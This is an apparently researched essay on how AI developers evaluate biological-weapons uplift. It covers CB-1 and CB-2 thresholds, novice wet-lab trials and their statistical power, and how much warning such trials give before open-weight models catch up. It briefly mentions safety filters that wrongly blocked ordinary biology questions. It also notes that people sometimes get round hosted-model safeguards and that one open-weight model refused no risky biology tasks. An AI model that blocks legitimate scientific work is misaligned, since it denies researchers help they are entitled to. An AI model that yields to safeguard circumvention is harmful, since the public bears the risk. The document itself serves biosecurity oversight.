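In Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the CB-1 threshold concerns help with non-novel chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached in its cards for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). As with Claude Opus 4, treating a threshold as reached determines which safeguards apply and doesn't require having observed a novice succeed in a laboratory.

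*CB Threat Models*, a summary of the assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, defines the CB-2 threshold as the ability to help even well-resourced expert teams create novel weapons that could cause more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. The model tended to make plans needlessly complicated, was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones, and was weak at tasks that needed a truly new approach.

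These are good reasons to think the model couldn't replace an expert. They are less reassuring about a team that already has experts, who could discard the bad ideas and keep the occasional good one. How much the model would help such a team depends on how quickly its experts can recognise a bad idea, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

No published bench trial appears to have tested novices using the models of 2026. The closest recent laboratory work from a developer is OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025), which reported that changes proposed by GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. The result shows that a model can improve a method, but the study did not compare beginners with and without AI.

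### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

A company that cannot rule out a danger has not proved that its model is safe, but it may also lack evidence that the model gives people the ability in question. This is the case for most models near a threshold, and the company's policy determines whether safety or danger has to be proved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) proposes a way to judge when a model has exceeded such a threshold, but a formal method still needs data from people.

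The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that safeguards cost society 1 unit in lost research and inconvenience, and that they prevent an average loss of 100 units if the model is dangerous. They are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

1 / 100 = 1%

If the safeguards stop only half of the harm, the figure rises to 2%. These numbers are invented, but a company should adopt safeguards long before it has proof, as long as the possible loss is far larger than their cost.

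It also follows that a weak trial shouldn't change the decision much. Say that a company gives a 10% chance to the possibility that its model doubles novices' odds of success, and regards that as dangerous. The Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

(0.10 × 0.64) / (0.10 × 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07

or 7%, so the company should keep its safeguards. To bring the estimate below 1%, the trial would need a better than 90% chance of detecting the effect. A company that waited for a significant result before acting would do worse still. Even if the danger were real, it would leave the model unprotected nearly two times out of three.

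Precaution also creates problems, and much of the burden falls on scientists. OpenAI trains its public models to give general insight into sensitive biology while withholding step-by-step instructions and detailed help with failed experiments. A student whose culture keeps dying needs that help. Anthropic expects its filters to block some legitimate requests, though only in a narrow range of traffic. Both companies offer fuller access to institutions they have vetted, which helps established laboratories but does little for a small one without the right connections.

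The two mistakes also differ in how easily a company can undo them. Anthropic said that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. A company can add filters to a hosted model after release, but it can't take back advice the model has already given, and it can't recall an open-weight model. In practice, companies may keep precautions after resolving the doubts that led to them. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro even though it had decided that neither that model nor Deep Think had reached the threshold. The losses to research from such precautions are hard to count because they consist mostly of experiments that people did more slowly or never tried.

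### Whether trained people would be a better group to watch

Some critics think the focus on novices is misplaced. They argue that a model should become dangerous first in the hands of someone with training, who knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and may need help with only one missing skill. By the time a complete beginner succeeds, they say, trained people will have had the same help for years. The record of past attacks gives them some support. The 2001 anthrax letters, which Transformer calls the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, killed five people, and the FBI attributed them to a government biodefence researcher.

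The developers' own evidence also supports this view. OpenAI's specialists expected experienced users to gain the most. Outside testers told Google DeepMind that Gemini 3 Pro might save technically trained users time but had minimal and sometimes negative value for people with less training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents could also let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

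A larger benefit to experts doesn't always mean a larger danger, though. AI speeds up a virologist who could already do the work, but this doesn't change the number of people capable of an attack. That number grows when AI supplies the last thing someone lacked, and the people closest to becoming capable probably have some training and one or two serious gaps.

The usual reply to the critics is that novices are vastly more numerous, so that even a tiny gain among them matters. Imagine that AI raises the success rate at some dangerous task from 5% to 25% among 200,000 trained people, and from 0.01% to 0.1% among 100 million untrained ones. The number of newly capable people would be

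200,000 × 0.20 = 40,000 trained

100,000,000 × 0.0009 = 90,000 untrained

If members of both groups were equally likely to want to do harm, novices would account for more than two-thirds of the added risk, despite a success rate of one in a thousand.

This reply is right about the size of the risk, but a novice trial would need to be very large to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% among novices, researchers would need more than 10,000 people in each arm, compared with about 50 for the rise among trained people. A trial of trained people could therefore detect a dangerous change that no affordable novice trial would find, and probably detect it earlier.

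Novices are also easier to study in other ways. Researchers can recruit many students by setting a simple limit on laboratory experience, whereas experts vary widely. One may have spent three years on cell culture and another twenty on virology. Experts also cost more to hire and would pass many harmless beginner tasks without help, leaving no room for AI to improve their results. Researchers could account for the differences between experts by having each one do two comparable tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, but it is hard to design two equally difficult laboratory tasks.

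The developers consider experts as well as novices. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI has named help for experts as a second route to misuse, alongside help for novices. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Once a company applies safeguards because of novices, the same filters also hinder trained users, except those it exempts. The critics' objection therefore matters most before a company applies safeguards, when it might take novices' failure as a reason to release a model without them.

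Anthropic's threshold includes people with science degrees, and OpenAI's includes novices with "basic relevant training". The Los Alamos and Active Site trials both excluded people who had completed a full laboratory course, although such people fit the thresholds and an improved model would probably help them first. A future trial could include them as a separate group, with the same tasks and the same random assignment to AI or the internet alone.

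## How many months of warning a trial can give

A trial is most useful as a warning if its result becomes known before an open-weight model matches the models that the novices used, since nobody can enforce safeguards after that. The lead time is therefore roughly

lead time = open-weight lag − time from release to result

where the open-weight lag is the time that open-weight models take to catch up with the model novices used in the trial.

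### The timetable of the 2025 trial

Righetti recounts in METR's post that the Active Site trial took a team of four over a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 people. After that, the dates for Claude Opus 4, one of the main models in the trial, were as follows.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's release to the first session | 22 May to 26 June 2025 | 35 |
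| Laboratory work | 26 June to 22 August 2025 | 57 |
| From the last session to the paper | 22 August 2025 to 18 February 2026 | 180 |
| Total | | 272 (8.9 months) |

The laboratory work took about a fifth of this time. Two-thirds of it passed after the participants had gone home.

The total leaves out most of the preparation, because the team was already at work when Opus 4 was released. If a team started planning on the day of a model's release and needed a year to prepare, its paper would come out about 20 months after the release.

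AI companies launched four frontier models during the eight weeks of laboratory work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out the day before the paper's date, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the day after. By the time of the paper, the best models scored about 8 points higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The trial's reassuring result was therefore also out of date, because it applied to models that the companies had already replaced.

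### If the trial had found a large effect

Imagine that novices with AI had done far better than novices without it, and that Opus 4 was good enough to produce this effect. An early estimate from Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of three months behind the best models. On that estimate an open-weight equivalent of Opus 4 would have appeared around 22 August 2025, which happens to be the last day of laboratory work. The lead time of the published paper would have been

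3 − 8.9 = −5.9 months

The public would have learned of the danger about six months after anyone could download a comparable model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. With that lag, the warning would have come five months late.

These are averages, and the lag for a particular model can be very different. Going by Epoch AI's scores, open-weight models overtook three of the trial's models on these dates:

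| Model in the trial | Release | Open-weight model that overtook it | Time to catch up | Lead time of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 25 July 2025 | 2 months | −7 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9 months | −1 month |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8 months | +2 months |

The margins of error on these scores are wide and overlap, so the dates are rough. Still, the warning could have been seven months late or two months early, depending on which model had given novices the ability. The trial was poorly suited to identifying that model because participants could switch between models freely.

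The calculation also assumes that two models with the same general score are equally useful to a beginner in a laboratory. This may overstate the usefulness of open-weight models, if their developers tune them to do well on public tests. On the other hand, people sometimes get round the safeguards on hosted models, which makes the same ability available before any open-weight model catches up.

### Whether the lag is different in biology

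Epoch AI's index measures general capability, and there seems to be no published estimate of how many months open-weight models trail in biology. The closest evidence comes from the safety organisation SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, so nobody would have to remove its safeguards to get help with such work.

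Estimates for other skills suggest that the lag in biology could be longer than the general lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on separate cyber skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. The Decoder reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the lag in biology had matched AISI's 2025 figures, a warning about Opus 4 would have had a lead time of between −3 and +1 months.

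Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Furniture assembly is very different from virology, but a novice whose experiment has gone wrong also needs a model that can work out from a photograph what someone did with their hands.

Researchers could measure a lag for biology without much difficulty by noting when a closed model first reached a given score on the Virology Capabilities Test and when an open-weight model first matched it. SecureBio already runs its tests on both kinds of model. But this would only measure a lag in test scores, which the Active Site trial showed are only loosely tied to success in the lab.

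### How much earlier the result could have come

The next table shows the recalculated lead time, in months, for a warning about Opus 4, depending on when the results were known. The last column uses the longer lag that Epoch AI found for cyber tasks and photographs.

| When the result is known | 3-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication, 18 February 2026 | −6 | −5 | −2 |
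| Shared privately, mid-November 2025 | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Last day of laboratory work, 22 August 2025 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| Day of the model's release, 22 May 2025 | +3 | +4 | +7 |

Nobody could have had the full result on the last day of the trial, because the researchers still had to finish scoring and find out who was in which arm. But some people had early results long before the public did. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results in November 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute told its forecasters about them at about the same time.

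A company that hosts its own model can tighten its safeguards as soon as it learns of private results, but a DNA supplier deciding how strictly to screen orders, or an open-weight developer about to publish a model, can act on them only if someone shares them. If the result had been large and positive, a one-page statement to governments and developers in September 2025 would have been a more useful warning than the full paper in February. Careful analysis need not have delayed such a statement for long, because Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which arm.

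Finishing a trial before the model's release would give the most warning, but companies don't currently leave enough time for one. Righetti says they typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 23 April. An eight-week trial that began on 2 April would have ended on 28 May, five weeks after the release.

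OpenAI could have waited, but that might not have added five weeks of warning. Open-weight developers are catching up with the whole industry, so a delay by OpenAI alone would have done little to slow them if its competitors had released similar models in the meantime.

### What a repeat of the same size could detect

All of this assumes that the trial detects the danger. Suppose researchers repeated the trial with newer models and the same number of people, and five of the 76 people in the internet arm again completed the core sequence. At least 13 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would then have to complete it for the result to be statistically significant, the same threshold as in 2025.

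The trial used Fisher's exact test, which asks how often chance alone would put that many of the successes in the LLM arm. With 13 successes there and five in the internet arm, the total is 18, and the probability is

P = Σ C(77, k) × C(76, 18 − k) / C(153, 18), for k from 13 to 18

which comes to about 0.041. (C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.) With 12 successes the figure is 0.064, just over the usual limit of 0.05. Thirteen successes would be a rate of 17%, more than three times the LLM arm's rate in 2025.

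Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect much less, with medians of 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The next table gives the chance of a significant result for these and other true success rates. It assumes that the true rate without AI stays at 6.6% and allows for random variation in both arms.

| True success rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 7% (forecast for 2026) | about 3% |
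| 11% (forecast for 2030) | about 16% |
| 17% | about 56% |
| 22% (a gain of 15 percentage points) | about 80% |
| 25% | about 90% |

(Hong and colleagues' own power figures for the 2025 trial are somewhat higher than these, probably because they come from a less strict test.)

A repeat of the trial would therefore probably detect a sudden jump of 15 percentage points but miss a slow rise. If the forecasters are right, the success rate with AI in 2030 will be two-thirds higher than the unaided rate, and a trial of this size will most likely find no significant difference. A trial would need about 500 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

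The true rate may exceed the forecasts, since newer models avoid several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. But even at a rate of 17%, well above the forecast for 2030, a trial of the same size would have little better than an even chance of setting off the alarm. Anyone repeating the trial at that size should decide beforehand what they will do if it finds, say, nine successes against five. That result would be weak evidence of uplift, but it is also what one would expect early in a real rise.

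### How early the virology test gives a warning

Written tests could provide the months of warning that a trial can't, if we knew how long it takes after a model scores highly for novices to become able to do the laboratory work. The evidence gives only a minimum for that delay. OpenAI released o3, which beat nearly all the experts on the VCT, on 16 April 2025. When the Active Site trial ended four months later, novices who could use o3 had shown no large uplift on the core sequence. If o3's VCT result is treated as the warning, it came at least four months before large uplift in the laboratory.

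The end of that interval is unknown because no published trial has tested novices with newer models. Novices may have gained the ability at the end of 2025 or in the summer of 2026, or they may still lack it. It would therefore be wrong to read "at least four months" as "about four months". Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that those patients survived at least until then and can't record the end of the study as the date of death.

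The interval also depends on which score counts as the warning. If the warning is a model outscoring every expert, which Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to do, the interval starts with that model's release on 19 February 2026. No laboratory trial has yet measured any part of this interval.

A long interval would leave plenty of time to prepare, but a company that has received the same warning for two years without seeing any harm may find it hard to keep taking the warning seriously. A new trial would help even if it again found no uplift, because it would raise the known minimum interval from four months to well over a year.

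### More frequent trials

The two trials a year that Righetti proposes would often be too slow, by themselves, to warn of an open-weight equivalent. A model released just after a trial begins has to wait almost six months for the next one. The laboratory work takes another two months and the analysis, optimistically, one, so results come three to nine months after release. If an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the original model, the results arrive between one month before it and five months after it, and on average two months after. If the analysis took six months, as it did in 2025, they would arrive seven months after it on average. Faster reporting would therefore gain about five months at very little cost, while eliminating the wait for the next trial would save about three months on average.

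Righetti accepts that the plan suits only releases that a company can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a hosted model needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says this reasoning fails when a release can't be rolled back, when the stakes between trials are too high or when the next trial is too far away. No open-weight release can be rolled back, so the case for testing before release is strongest for developers of open-weight models.

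He also suggests a "continuous" trial for a period when constant evidence is needed. New participants would keep joining, and researchers would track how they do as new models come out. The first group to start with a new model would finish two months after its release. If analysis takes a month and the lag is four months, the lead time is one month. Researchers could also keep each participant on the model that was newest when they joined, to show which model made the difference.

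A continuous trial would slowly improve the estimate of how novices do without AI. If three groups of 76 had each produced five successes with only the internet, a new LLM arm of 77 would need 11 successes for a significant result, instead of the 13 needed with one such group. The improvement is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the LLM arm. Older internet groups also become less comparable as the web and the participants change.

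Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. Because successes are so few, the exact test gives a false positive in only about 2% to 3% of trials, but ten trials over five years would have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one false positive.

### Watching the separate steps

Far more people succeed at the easier tasks than at the whole core sequence, so a trial can detect a smaller relative gain on those tasks. In cell culture, one more success in the LLM arm in 2025 would have made the difference statistically significant, with a success rate only 1.27 times that of the internet arm. For the core sequence, the ratio had to be 2.6 to reach significance.

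Active Site similarly notes that because about 6% of each group in its trial succeeded at all three core tasks, one or two lucky participants can swing the comparison, and that success rates nearer 50% allow a more precise one. Hong and colleagues recommend measuring progress step by step in future trials for a similar reason.

It is hard to know what a gain on the early steps warns of. In 2025 the LLM arm tended to get further on the separate tasks, but no more of its members completed the core sequence than in the other arm. Anyone who treated progress on the steps as the alarm would have acted then. That might have been premature, or the gain might have been an accurate sign of what the next models would do, and researchers would need a later trial to find out. With five tasks, there is also a chance of up to 23% that at least one will show a significant difference by luck, so researchers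 need to say in advance which one counts.

The longer trials that Hong and colleagues suggest would better test what a patient person can do, but each extra month in the laboratory shortens the lead time by a month. Recruiting more people would raise the number of successes without shortening it.

### Money and people

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Two such trials a year would cost $3.8 million, and a single trial with 500 people in each arm would cost about $12 million at the same rate per participant. Both figures are probably too high, since Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed. He adds that written tests cost more than they seem to, because models beat most of them within months and someone then has to pay for new ones.

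Righetti thinks that such trials are limited mainly by a shortage of people who can run them, especially people with a talent for operations. Some of the work is also new, such as teaching novices to get the best out of models that nobody has used for long, and searching hundreds of pages of conversation for bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues published their search of the 2025 transcripts more than 14 months after the last session, when companies had long since replaced the models it describes.

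Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial. A permanent team with a laboratory, approved procedures and a list of willing participants would avoid most of the year of preparation. It could also run larger trials, which would improve detection more than repeating the same small trial more often.

### Preparing before the result

A company that starts building safeguards only after a trial has shown a danger must subtract the building time from whatever warning it gets. If it receives the result three months after release and needs four more months to build its filters, the model will have gone without them for seven months. Righetti suggests that companies have tested safeguards ready and also think in advance about what result would make them rely on those safeguards in earnest.

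Early use also gives a company time to correct mistakes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. It is much better to make such corrections while the danger is still in doubt than during an emergency, when a company might have to choose between blocking legitimate scientists and leaving a gap in its protections.

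Filters on hosted models don't help against an open-weight model that has already caught up. The remaining defences are outside the model, such as DNA order screening, early outbreak detection, and vaccines. These are worth having even if the lead time is negative, and they also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

The UK government is funding defences of this kind. In October 2026 it announced a new non-profit, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as the first in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly in computing, credits for using their models and technical support. The lab will begin with tools for detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

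The announcement doesn't mention novice trials, though the lab could be a good partner for one before a model's release because it will have trusted access to the companies' most capable relevant models. The AI Security Institute, which has already run studies of novices doing laboratory work, is more likely to run such trials. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the institute will receive another £120 million for testing and research under the same package. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would use only a small part of that.
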